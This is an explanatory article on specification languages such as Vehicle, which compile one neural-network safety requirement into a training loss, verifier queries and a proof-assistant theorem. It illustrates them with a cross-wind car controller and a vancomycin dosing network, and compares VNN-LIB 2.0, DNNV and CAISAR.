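# Specification languages that compile one requirement into both a training loss and a verifier query

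## Requirements, training losses, verifier queries and trace links

A neural network is a program that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. When a network steers a car or controls a drone's pitch, someone has to state what it must never do, and that requirement has to take two forms. Training software uses a loss, a number that training tries to make small. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of the trained network, takes a query, a set of constraints to solve. By default, an engineer writes the loss and the query separately, in different notations. Specification languages such as Vehicle generate both from a single text.

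### A car in a cross-wind

A small control problem can show all the parts. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) adapts it from an older verification exercise. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. Its position is its signed distance from the centre line, so it is on the road while its position is between −3 and 3. A wind blows across the road, and its speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. At every step, a controller receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $p$, and outputs $y$, a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road.

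That requirement concerns the car, the wind and the sensor together, while a network in the controller's place determines only $y$. Daggitt and colleagues therefore derive a requirement on $y$ alone. Whenever $x$ and $p$ both lie within ±3.25,

$$-1.25 < y + 2x - p < 1.25.$$

The limits of 1.25 and 3.25 follow from the model, in which each step adds the car's velocity and the wind speed to its position. If nothing changes, a car that has moved from $p$ to $x$ will move the same distance again, to $2x - p$. The controller's correction $y$ shifts this to $y + 2x - p$, which is a forecast of the next position. The forecast can be wrong by at most 1.75, because the error in the current reading counts twice (0.5), the error in the previous one counts once (0.25), and the wind speed can change by 1. Subtracting 1.75 from the 3 metres of road on each side gives the limit of 1.25 on the forecast.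 The limit of 3.25 on the readings is the half-width of the road plus the sensor error. So if two successive positions are on the road, the next one is too, and so, by induction, is every later one.

If the readings are 0 and then 1, the car is heading for 2, and $y$ must lie between −3.25 and −0.75. A controller that outputs −0.5 gives a forecast of 1.5, and with the worst wind and sensor errors the car ends up at 3.25, a quarter of a metre off the road.

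For every pair of readings, the permitted values of $y$ form an interval 2.5 wide, so the requirement rules out dangerous steering without prescribing an exact value. Daggitt and colleagues rightly call their example a toy, since the formula $y = p - 2x$ meets the requirement without any machine learning by making the forecast exactly zero every time.

### Fitting a function to examples

A network is a function $f$ from vectors of $m$ numbers to vectors of $n$ numbers. The car's controller has $m = 2$ and $n = 1$. Vehicle's *Introduction* describes a network as neurons joined by arrows, in which each arrow has a weight that multiplies the number passing along it, and each neuron adds up the numbers it receives. Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineer chooses the layout, and training sets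 the weights, which are usually written together as $\theta$.

For training one needs examples, each an input $x$ with a desired output $y$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows as the network's output departs from the desired one. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y; f_\theta)\right].$$

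The usual training method is gradient descent. As AudioLabs Erlangen's *PCPT Teaser* explains, a gradient collects the rates at which a function changes with each of its inputs, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, adjusts the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method works only if a small change in the weights produces a small, measurable change in the loss, so a true-or-false verdict alone cannot serve as the loss.

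Every term in that average comes from the data. The car requirement covers a whole square of possible readings, most of which no data set will contain. A log of ordinary driving would hardly ever show a reading of −3.25 followed by one of 3.25. The requirement still applies there (it puts $y$ between −11 and −8.5), but the network's output at that point does not affect the loss. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) make the general point about robustness, the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. They argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property also covers inputs outside the data set. A network may still happen to satisfy such a property, but the loss does not ensure it.

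Random tests can greatly overstate how reliably a network satisfies a property. In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using examples only, and it classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. They then tested whether every output stayed within 0.05 of its original value when no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This property held in 85.64% of cases with one random variation of each test image, but in only 0.49% when they used gradient search to look for the worst variation. The share of cases that survive such an attack is called the network's constraint security. A second network, which controlled a gliding drone, was supposed to pitch the drone down whenever it was far above its intended path. It did so on 96.88% of random samples and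 on 34.38% under attack. The digit property is strict and the network wasn't trained to satisfy it, so the gap between the two kinds of test matters more than the low score itself.

### Searching for a counterexample

More tests do not close that gap. A one-centimetre grid over the car's readings has 423,801 points, and the network could still fail between them. A verifier checks the whole region. It holds the network's weights fixed and searches over inputs, whereas training searches over weights using a fixed set of examples.

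Cordeiro and colleagues give the standard form of the problem. There is a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output, and the verifier must decide whether

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

For the car, $P$ is "both readings lie within ±3.25" and $Q$ is "the forecast lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25". A counterexample is an input for which $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. One counterexample is enough to refute the property, whereas testing individual inputs can't prove it, however many of them pass. Verifiers also work by searching for values that satisfy a set of constraints. For both reasons, the engineer writes a query that describes failure, combining $P$ with the negation of $Q$. The desired answer is "no solution", which means that no counterexample exists.

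*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of a query on a network with five inputs and two outputs, $y_0$ and $y_1$. The query restricts two of the inputs to the range from 0.5 to 1 and the other three to the range from 0 to 0.5, then adds the unwanted outcome, $y_1 \le y_0$. A verifier can return SAT (satisfiable) with the input (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), for which $y_0$ is 16.2 and $y_1$ is 7.4. If no such input existed, the result would be UNSAT, and the property $y_1 > y_0$ would hold everywhere in the region.

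An UNSAT answer proves that no counterexample exists only if the search is exhaustive. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reserves the word "verifier" for a program that is both sound and complete, where complete means that it always finds a counterexample if there is one. A falsifier is sound but incomplete. The gradient attack on the digit network was a falsifier, so each violation it found was real, but the 0.49% of cases in which it found none are unproven.

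A solver can exhaustively check infinitely many inputs because a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Within each piece, the solver can use algebra to check every input at once. The search can take a long time because the number of pieces can become enormous.

### One sentence, written twice

Suppose the car's network takes its readings directly in metres, as in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*. An engineer working by hand would write something like this for training:

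```
x = uniform(-3.25, 3.25)        # current reading
p = uniform(-3.25, 3.25)        # previous reading
y = controller(x, p)
penalty = max(0, abs(y + 2*x - p) - 1.25)
loss = lam * prediction_loss + (1 - lam) * penalty
```

The penalty is zero while the forecast stays within its limits and grows as the forecast moves further outside them, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. The factor `lam` sets the weight of the examples relative to the requirement. In the case above, with readings of 0 and 1 and an output of −0.5, the penalty is 0.25.

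For checking, the same engineer would write two queries:

```
query 1                        query 2
-3.25 <= x <= 3.25             -3.25 <= x <= 3.25
-3.25 <= p <= 3.25             -3.25 <= p <= 3.25
y + 2x - p >= 1.25             y + 2x - p <= -1.25
```

The requirement compiles into two queries because the forecast can fail on either side, and verifiers typically accept only constraints that must all hold at once. The controller satisfies the requirement if both queries return UNSAT.

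The two texts have almost no line in common, and they can easily end up stating different requirements. In Daggitt and colleagues' paper, for example, the formula bounds the absolute value of $y + 2x - p$, but the English gloss gives only the upper limit. An engineer who coded the penalty from the gloss would leave out `abs`, and a network that drove the car off one side of the road would incur no penalty. Someone thinking of the road instead of the sensor might draw training samples from ±3 and leave the outer strip untrained. The units can also be mismatched. The specification in Daggitt and colleagues' paper rescales the readings to numbers between 0 and 1 before the network receives them, while the one in *Exporting to Agda* does not, and each is right for its own network. If a query uses metres but the network expects rescaled numbers, the query concerns inputs that will never occur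 on the road.

Mistakes in the penalty tend to surface because the verifier then finds a counterexample, but mistakes in the query may go unnoticed. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the common query format, leaves the negation to the person writing the query. If that person carelessly negates the car's condition by asking for a forecast both above 1.25 and below −1.25, no number can satisfy the query. The verifier will then return UNSAT for every network, and the engineer will read that as a proof of safety.

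Published research contains mismatches of this kind. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst nearby input that a gradient search can find, improves what Flinkow and colleagues call standard robustness, which requires that the outputs move by no more than a set amount. Most verification work checks a different property, classification robustness, which requires that the correct class keep the top score. If two scores go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the class changes even though the outputs have barely moved. A fall in the top score from 0.9 to 0.6 is a much larger movement, but it can leave the class unchanged. Cordeiro and colleagues treat such discrepancies as a main argument for a single specification language. Several of these researchers also build Vehicle, and their examples show that the mismatch occurs but not how often it causes problems for working engineers.

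### Linking a requirement to weights

In safety-critical industries, engineers also have to show which part of the product implements which requirement. The record of such a connection is called a trace link. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace link as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement the function implements. Trace links are useful because a missing one can reveal a problem. Code that nobody can link to a requirement may be unnecessary or may add unwanted behaviour, and a requirement with no code linked to it has probably been forgotten.

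In a network, it is hard to decide where to put the comment. If the car's controller were a single neuron with weights −2 and 1, it would compute $p - 2x$, and an engineer could write the requirement's number beside those two weights. Daggitt and colleagues' controller has three densely connected layers. Its behaviour at any pair of readings depends on many weights, and the same weights are used for every other pair, so no particular subset of them keeps the car on the road. Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking weights to the training examples that influenced them most. Software could create these links automatically, but they rejected the idea because nobody can interpret the role of one particular neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise reports that engineers can trace requirements to training data, learning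 parameters and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the network that deal with a given issue.

Aravantinos and Diehl proposed linking the engineers' decisions instead, by recording for each new version of the network the measurement that showed it was better than the last. Their paper reports no trial of the proposal, and the safety conference SAFECOMP rejected it. One reviewer objected that their scheme for linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network meets its requirements.

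The loss and the query are easier to link to, since both are short texts that a person can read, but neither is part of the product. The loss shapes the weights but remains in the training code, and the query yields evidence about weights that someone else may have trained differently. When an engineer has written both by hand, each link also depends on their judgement that the code means the same as the requirement. Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, recall their field's more ambitious goal that the engineering process should produce links without anyone having to think about making them.

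## The case for writing the requirement once

Vehicle's developers are mainly interested in proofs about whole systems. If a car's controller contains a neural network, a proof that the car stays on the road has to join a proof about the ordinary code to a proof about the network. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this join is the weak point of current practice. They propose writing the network's requirement once and generating what each tool needs from it.

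### From the network to the road

Let the program $s$ be everything around the network, which for the car means the steering software and a model of the road, the wind and the sensor. The program needs a function $h$ that turns meaningful quantities into a decision, and engineers train a network $f$ to approximate it. The network only handles plain vectors, so ordinary code has to convert its inputs and outputs. An embedding function $e$ turns metres or headings into network inputs, and an unembedding function $u$ turns the outputs back into something meaningful. The program therefore calls the composite $u \circ f \circ e$.

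The goal is to prove a system property $\Psi$ of the complete program. Daggitt and colleagues introduce a solution property $\Phi$, which concerns the composite, and a network property $\Xi$, which concerns the bare network. They then split the proof into three statements:

$$\forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

$$\forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$$

$$\Xi(f)$$

The trained network satisfies $\Xi$, so the composite satisfies $\Phi$, and therefore the whole program satisfies $\Psi$. Both implications hold for every function and neither depends on the network's weights, so an engineer who retrains the network only has to prove $\Xi(f)$ again.

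For the car, $\Psi$ is that it never leaves the road, and $\Phi$ is the rule that keeps the forecast $y + 2x - p$ between −1.25 and 1.25. The embedding function in Daggitt and colleagues' version rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The unembedding function leaves the output alone. If $a$ and $b$ are the rescaled current and previous readings, $\Xi$ says that whenever both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

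$$2.75 < y + 16a - 8b < 5.25.$$

This is the same rule, since $2x - p$ equals $16a - 8b - 4$, but nothing in it refers to the road any more. Someone who knows about cars can check $\Phi$ against the width of the lane, but would have to do a calculation to see whether 0.90625 is right.

### Why the middle step falls between two tools

Proof assistants, such as Agda, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, are programs that check every step of a proof as a person builds it. They suit the implication from $\Phi$ to $\Psi$, which concerns ordinary code and physics and may need induction or calculus. They are poorly suited to $\Xi(f)$, because they work best on problems that break into meaningful parts, and a network has no such parts. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, compared with millions for specialised verifiers.

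Those verifiers can prove $\Xi(f)$ but cannot get from $\Xi$ to $\Phi$. They work with real numbers passing through a network, whereas $e$ and $u$ can contain arbitrary code and the problem space can include switches and categories. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that engineers encode as 1 or 0. The usual query allows any value from 0 to 1, so a verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither yes nor no. A query restricted to 0 and 1 is exact, but every extra case makes the search require much more computation.

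A proof assistant could express the middle step, but a person would first have to type in $\Xi$ and then reason about it. For the car, that means typing a handful of odd-looking constants. For images it is impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

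In practice, people write the property three times, in Python for training, as queries for the verifier and as a theorem for the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues object that this rests on "an informal judgement" that the three versions agree. The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on how often people get the translation wrong. Even if a machine has checked every other step, the conclusion is only as reliable as somebody's reading of three notations side by side. The problem also occurs in careful work. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, identify the nearest earlier attempt as one by Teuber and colleagues, who proved the system part in one tool and the network part in another, then combined the two results with pen and paper.

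### What the engineer writes

In Vehicle, the engineer writes down $\Phi$ and $e$ (and $u$, where it does anything), and the compiler derives $\Xi$. A specification for the car looks roughly like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
current  = 0
previous = 1

type Correction = Tensor Real [1]

@network
controller : Readings -> Correction

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

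inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

forecastOk : Readings -> Bool
forecastOk r =
  let y = controller (rescale r) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < y + 2 * (r ! current) - r ! previous < 1.25

@property
staysSafe : Bool
staysSafe = forall r . inRange r => forecastOk r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and `Tensor Real [2]` is a list of exactly two real numbers. The exclamation mark selects an element. Because the size is part of the type, the compiler rejects a specification that tries to access a third reading or passes the controller's output where its input should go. The listing in Daggitt and colleagues' paper contains a mistake of this kind, which a human reader easily misses but the type-checker would catch. It declares that the output condition applies to an `Output`, which has one element, and then reads two sensor values from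 it.

The `@network` line declares the controller's name and type but not its weights. The engineer supplies the weights file when running the compiler, so the same specification can be used before the network exists and after every retraining. Similarly, `@parameter` introduces a value the engineer may not know in advance, such as the sensor's maximum error, and `@dataset` introduces an external file. A robustness specification can therefore state one property for each image in a dataset without including the images themselves. `@property` marks a requirement the network must satisfy.

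The quantifier `forall r` ranges over every pair of real numbers. Engineers can use quantifiers, conditions and their own functions fairly freely, but verifiers cannot handle every property that results. As Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains, a quantified variable may not be multiplied by itself or by another one, and a "for all" may not contain a "there exists" or the reverse. Vehicle can still parse such a property, but it produces an error identifying the problematic expression instead of queries. This is useful because some of the team's specifications run to more than 300 lines. Daggitt and colleagues say that their language makes properties easier to state and read but does not extend what the underlying verifier can prove.

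The authors also claim that experts with no knowledge of machine learning can read and check these specifications. This is plausible for the car specification, which uses metres and road limits. But the paper reports no trial with such readers, and `foreach` and `!` are programming notation. The authors restrict the method to domains where someone can state the requirement, which currently excludes most language and vision tasks.

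### One file, three outputs

The three target tools accept different inputs, so the compiler has to analyse the same formula in three ways. For a loss, it must identify the parts that gradient descent can work on. For a verifier query, it must check that the constraints are linear and the quantifiers don't alternate. For a proof assistant, it must separate conditions that a program can evaluate from statements that need a proof. According to Daggitt and colleagues in the 2026 paper, Vehicle makes each of these distinctions by running its type-checker again with different rules, so an engineer never has to mark them in the specification.

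For training, the compiler turns each property into a function that takes a network and returns a number measuring how badly the network violates the property. It separates the formula into a region to search (both readings within ±3.25) and a condition to score (the forecast within its limits). It scores the condition using a differentiable logic, which translates logical connectives into arithmetic. Vehicle's *Training with a specification* describes the default search, which draws ten samples from the region and moves them for five steps in the direction that increases the violation. The function's output replaces the hand-written penalty in the training code. The sampling region and the bounds in the verifier query come from the same line of the specification, so they can't diverge.

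For verification, the compiler produces the car's two queries for Marabou, now in rescaled units. Marabou is a verifier that is sound and complete for networks like this one in exact arithmetic. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it into the specification's units. For the faulty controller that outputs −0.5 after readings of 0 and then 1, Marabou could report the inputs 0.625 and 0.5, and the engineer would see a current reading of 1 metre and a previous reading of 0.

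The output for the proof assistant restates the specification in that tool's language. In the Agda version, the controller is a postulate, a name with a type but no definition, and the property is a theorem about it. Agda accepts the verifier's stored result instead of proving the theorem itself. This keeps the controller's millions of weights out of the proof assistant, but it means users have to trust the Vehicle compiler. The translations to the loss and to the queries have machine-checked proofs, but as of the 2025 paper the translation to Agda had none.

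### Keeping the car on the road for ever

Marabou checks a single call to the controller, but the requirement covers a journey of any length. The Agda proof extends Marabou's result to the whole journey.

Daggitt and colleagues' model of the car tracks four numbers: wind speed, position, velocity and the latest sensor reading. At each step, an observation supplies two more, the shift in wind speed and the sensor error. The shift changes the wind speed, the car moves by its velocity plus the new wind speed, the sensor reports the new position plus the error, and the controller adds its correction to the velocity. A journey is a list of observations. The theorem is that if the wind and the sensor stay within their limits at every step, the car is on the road at the end. Since the list can have any length, the theorem covers every moment of every such journey.

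The proof turns the reasoning behind the 1.25 limit into an induction over the list. "The car is on the road" is too weak to carry through the induction by itself, because a car can be on the road and about to leave it at speed. It helps to follow a second quantity,

$$q = \text{position} + \text{velocity} + \text{wind speed},$$

which is where the car will be after the next step if the wind does not shift. Suppose the car is on the road, its last reading was accurate to 0.25, and $q$ lies strictly between −2 and 2. A shift of at most 1 then leaves the car less than 3 metres from the centre line, so it is still on the road. The controller now acts on the new reading $x$ and the old one $p$, and a little algebra gives the new value of $q$ as

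$$q' = (y + 2x - p) - 2\varepsilon_x + \varepsilon_p,$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the errors in the two readings. By $\Phi$ the bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size, and the errors add at most 0.75. So $q'$ also lies between −2 and 2, and the car is ready for the next observation.

The argument assumes only $\Phi$ about the network, and it also tests whether $\Phi$ is strong enough. If someone had typed 1.5 instead of 1.25 into the specification, $q'$ could reach 2.25 and the induction would fail, even if the network passed every query. A team that uses only the loss and the queries doesn't get this check.

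Automatic tools can analyse a network and its surroundings together by following the set of possible states forward in time. Daggitt and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that these tools usually give guarantees for only a limited number of steps, and that their performance drops as the system or the time span grows. A bounded guarantee is not enough for a car that must never leave the road.

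### Verify, retrain, verify again

Networks often fail to learn a property from data, so the first verification is likely to produce a counterexample. The engineer then trains further with the loss from the same specification file, exports the new weights and runs the queries again. Researchers working on Vehicle call this cycle continuous verification. Because the formula stays the same in every round, a network that eventually passes has passed the same test that earlier versions failed.

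The advantage is clearer when the requirement changes. Suppose the car gets a better sensor, with a maximum error of 0.1. The limit on the readings becomes 3.1 and the limit on the forecast becomes 1.7. An engineer using the specification changes those two numbers, and the compiler regenerates the rest. An engineer working by hand would have to correct the sampling range and the threshold in the training code, replace 0.09375 and 0.90625 with 0.1125 and 0.8875 throughout both queries, change 2.75 and 5.25 to 2.3 and 5.7, and then edit the theorem.

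The cycle of training and verification is not guaranteed to end. Each round of verification can take hours or days, and Daggitt and colleagues call it an open problem to train a network that is guaranteed to satisfy its specification.

### From DL2 to a dosing controller

Compiling logic for use with a network predates Vehicle. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues presented DL2, which uses one logical language both to train a network and to search it for inputs that meet a stated condition. DL2 searches by following gradients, so it is a falsifier and cannot replace a verifier. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) places DL2 and Vehicle in a single line of work on turning specifications into losses. Vehicle began with verification. Its first paper, in 2022, was about connecting verifiers to proof assistants, and by 2023 its compiler also produced losses for TensorFlow, a machine-learning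 library.

By mid-2026, Vehicle supported both PyTorch and TensorFlow for training. Its documentation names Vehicle's own differentiable logic as the default in one place and DL2 in another. The choice affects the result, so it is safer to set the logic explicitly. Marabou is still the only verifier Vehicle can run itself, which is a limitation, although Vehicle can also write queries in VNN-LIB for use elsewhere. CAISAR, a French platform with its own specification language, supports many more verifiers but doesn't generate a training loss. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes Vehicle's language as promising and adds that such languages must compile to a wide range of verifiers to benefit from existing tools.

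Proof assistants have seen the most progress. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* lists Agda and Rocq. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues add Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a commercial system that banks use, and prove the car's safety in all four. The choice of proof assistant matters because their libraries differ greatly. Rocq has extensive libraries for calculus, but Agda's standard library has no agreed definition of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions.

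Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) needed that calculus in *Vancomycert* for a harder problem than the car. Their network uses a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

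The decomposition works as it did for the car. After each dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Sirman and colleagues require that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stay within the limit. If every dose has passed its peak before the next one, the drug already in the blood can only decline while the new dose takes effect, so the total stays within the limit. They proved this by induction in Rocq and used Marabou to check the network. Marabou cannot handle the exponential concentration curves, but the peak is the dose multiplied by a constant that depends only on the patient. The exponentials therefore become fixed numbers, and the condition on the network is linear.

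An error in the paper also supports the case for formal specifications. The fixed numbers are irrational, so Sirman and colleagues replace them with upper or lower bounds, and which bound is safe depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. The explanation in the text reverses the two cases, but the specification in the appendix has them right. A specification that followed the text would have underestimated the peak, and the Rocq proof should then have failed.

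The study is incomplete evidence for the whole approach. Sirman and colleagues call it the first to exercise Vehicle's full pipeline, but they trained the network on simulated doses with an ordinary squared-error loss instead of the compiled loss. The result therefore supports sharing a specification between a verifier and a proof assistant, but provides no evidence about sharing it with training. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The theorem's total counts only the doses that the controller gives and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. This omission looks easy to fix, but no compiler would have detected it, because it lies in $\Psi$, which people still have to get right. The study is also not an independent test of Vehicle, since three of its authors also worked on the 2026 Vehicle paper.

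### One language for everything

Vehicle shares a specification among tools that are otherwise separate. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more radical ideal, in which one language expresses the training code, the network, the specification and the proof. They favour a dependently typed language, in which a type can express almost any mathematical property and a program has the type only if it has the property. For example, "a controller that keeps the forecast within 1.25" would be a type, and a network that broke the rule would not compile.

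Much of the remaining machinery would then be unnecessary. The proof would be part of the program, and the type-checker would check it, so nobody would have to trust a stored result from an external verifier. The language could also express facts that Vehicle cannot, such as whether training converges or whether the code that multiplies matrices is correct. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which round. If a specification assumed real numbers, the type-checker would reject a floating-point implementation, and the engineer would have to state which properties of rounded arithmetic the proof needs. Training would become a form of program synthesis, which Cordeiro and colleagues expect to be much easier than checking a finished network against a specification.

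The drawback is that every library inside the boundary needs a proof. Practically all training depends on standard numerical libraries, which would void the guarantee until someone verified or replaced them. The ideal makes every conversion between metres and network inputs explicit in the types, but the embedding gap remains because a person or a compiler still has to translate the proof between the two.

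Cordeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone will build this soon. Existing training frameworks and verifiers are much further along, and type-checkers are slow on properties this complex. In the short term, they recommend keeping one expressive specification language and connecting it to existing tools through precisely specified interfaces, ideally with proof certificates that a small program can check. Vehicle is an early, partial version of that plan.

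Daggitt and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers, and their 2026 paper argues in more detail against putting everything inside today's proof assistants. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported three. Its authors know of no proof assistant that can call a modern training library or put a network on custom hardware, and they doubt that machine-learning engineers would agree to work in one. By their count, supporting each of the four proof assistants took fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler, while connecting to training and verification tools took about 64,000. A team working inside one proof assistant would have to write those connections again and could not reuse them in another.

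## The case for keeping training and verification apart

Several tool builders share a specification among many verifiers but take the trained network as given, so they don't generate a training loss from the specification. Safety engineers have an older objection to generating both the loss and the query from one text, because a check derived from the same text as the product can contain the same mistakes.

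### A common format for queries

Most verifiers read the network from one file and the query from another. The network is usually in ONNX, which the main training libraries can export. The query is usually in VNN-LIB, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) calls widely adopted. Many verifiers use it each year in VNN-COMP, the field's main competition.

In version 1.0, a query is a list of assertions and does not mention the network. By convention, variables whose names begin with X are the network's inputs and those whose names begin with Y are its outputs. The verifier searches for inputs that make every assertion true.

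The car's query is short because the controller has only two inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues' robustness example uses images of 792 numbers each. Robustness can be written in one line of mathematics because a single letter can stand for the whole image. But a variable in VNN-LIB 1.0 holds one number, so the file needs a lower and an upper bound for each of the 792, or 1,584 bounds on the inputs alone. These bounds are all centred on one image, and the format cannot refer to a dataset, so a thousand images need a thousand sets of bounds.

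The length is mostly a nuisance, since a program can write such files. Cordeiro and colleagues' more serious complaint, from January 2025, was that VNN-LIB had no formal syntax or semantics, so no document fixed which files were valid or exactly what problem a valid file described. ONNX had the same weakness. Its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, by saying that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues report that verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of VNN-LIB. This lack of formal semantics also affects compilers such as Vehicle's, because nobody can prove a translation correct unless both the source and target languages have a mathematical meaning.

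Roy and colleagues presented the theory behind version 2.0 in May 2026. For a controller that takes its readings in metres, the car's query would look like this, after an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  r float32 [2])
  (declare-output y float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= r[0] -3.25) (<= r[0] 3.25)))
(assert (and (>= r[1] -3.25) (<= r[1] 3.25)))
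(assert (or  (>= (- (+ y[0] (* 2.0 r[0])) r[1])  1.25)
             (<= (- (+ y[0] (* 2.0 r[0])) r[1]) -1.25)))
```

Operators come before their arguments, and the `or` covers both sides of the road in one file. The declaration describes the shape of the network but doesn't name a particular model, so the file survives retraining. The verifier has to decide whether

$$\exists X:\ \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![a]\!]^{\Delta(X)}$$

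Here $X$ assigns a value to every declared input, $\Delta(X)$ is the table of values from running the network on $X$, and $A$ is the list of assertions. For the car, $X$ is a pair of readings, the table contains those readings and the controller's correction, and the formula is true if some pair of readings leads to a bad forecast.

Running the network is the awkward part of this definition, because ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what any model format must supply: its numeric types, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of comparison and arithmetic. They call this list a network theory and define VNN-LIB relative to it, so a new release of ONNX changes the theory but not the query language. The solution is neat, but ONNX still needs a formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of ONNX since 2024 and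 has not announced a release date.

The type `float32` in the query means that the verifier must model the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. An author who writes `real` instead explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, and accepts that its answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

Version 2.0 also lets a specification declare several networks, or the same network twice, so an engineer could compare a retrained controller with its predecessor or check that mirrored readings always produce mirrored corrections. People used to merge the networks into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody would deploy the merged file.

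VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no quantifiers, so a person or a compiler has to negate the requirement. Each assertion still refers to individual numbers, so the image property is as long as before. Variables can stand only for values that enter, leave or pass through a network, so the car's position in metres has no variable if the controller expects rescaled readings. VNN-LIB 2.0 is therefore a better target for a language like Vehicle's, but it doesn't replace one. Matthew Daggitt worked on both Vehicle and VNN-LIB 2.0. The VNN-LIB team also wrote the whole definition in Agda, so that compiler writers can prove their compilers' output correct against it. The team reports that the developers of several leading verifiers have committed to the new version.

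### One specification, many verifiers

Other projects give engineers a more readable language and translate it for whichever verifier they choose. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, compared 13 verifiers and found little overlap in their input formats. For some, a new requirement meant changing the verifier's source code. The DNNV framework takes a network and a property written in DNNP, a Python-based language, and converts both into the chosen verifier's format. If a verifier lacks an operation that the network uses, DNNV can often rewrite the network into an equivalent one without it. These conversions raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

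A DNNP property can import the same Python code that loaded and rescaled the training data. This removes one cause of mismatched units, but a mistake in that code then affects both the training and the query. Daggitt and colleagues objected in 2022 that DNNP is hard to connect to a proof assistant because it has no type system and relies on Python's semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues add that it lacks quantifiers, but this appears to be wrong, since the example in Shriver and colleagues' paper uses `Forall`.

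CAISAR uses WhyML, a typed language from Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that no single verifier handles every problem efficiently, but several together cover a growing number of problems. By 2025, CAISAR could translate one specification for nine tools.

CAISAR also bridges the embedding gap, but it changes the network to match the specification, whereas Vehicle changes the numbers in the query to match the network's inputs. The engineer writes the rescaling in WhyML, and CAISAR adds it to the front of the network as extra operations. For the car, the verifier would then receive a network that accepts inputs in metres.

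*The CAISAR Platform* reports a test of this method on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One published requirement includes a distance of 55,947.691 feet, but the version in Marabou's repository uses rescaled values. The CAISAR team ran ten properties in both forms. The verifier PyRAT proved six in rescaled units but only two when the network had to do the rescaling, and it ran out of time on the other eight. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answer in both forms on seven properties and crashed on three. Part of the slowdown arises because the steps CAISAR adds handle inputs one at a time, while verifiers are fastest on large arrays.

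In the same experiment, the Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none, but only when the network did the rescaling. It also reported a counterexample to a rescaled property that Marabou itself had proved. Floating-point warnings appeared during that run, and the team told Marabou's developers about the inconsistency. A user with only one verifier, as in Vehicle's own pipeline, would have had less reason to doubt the result.

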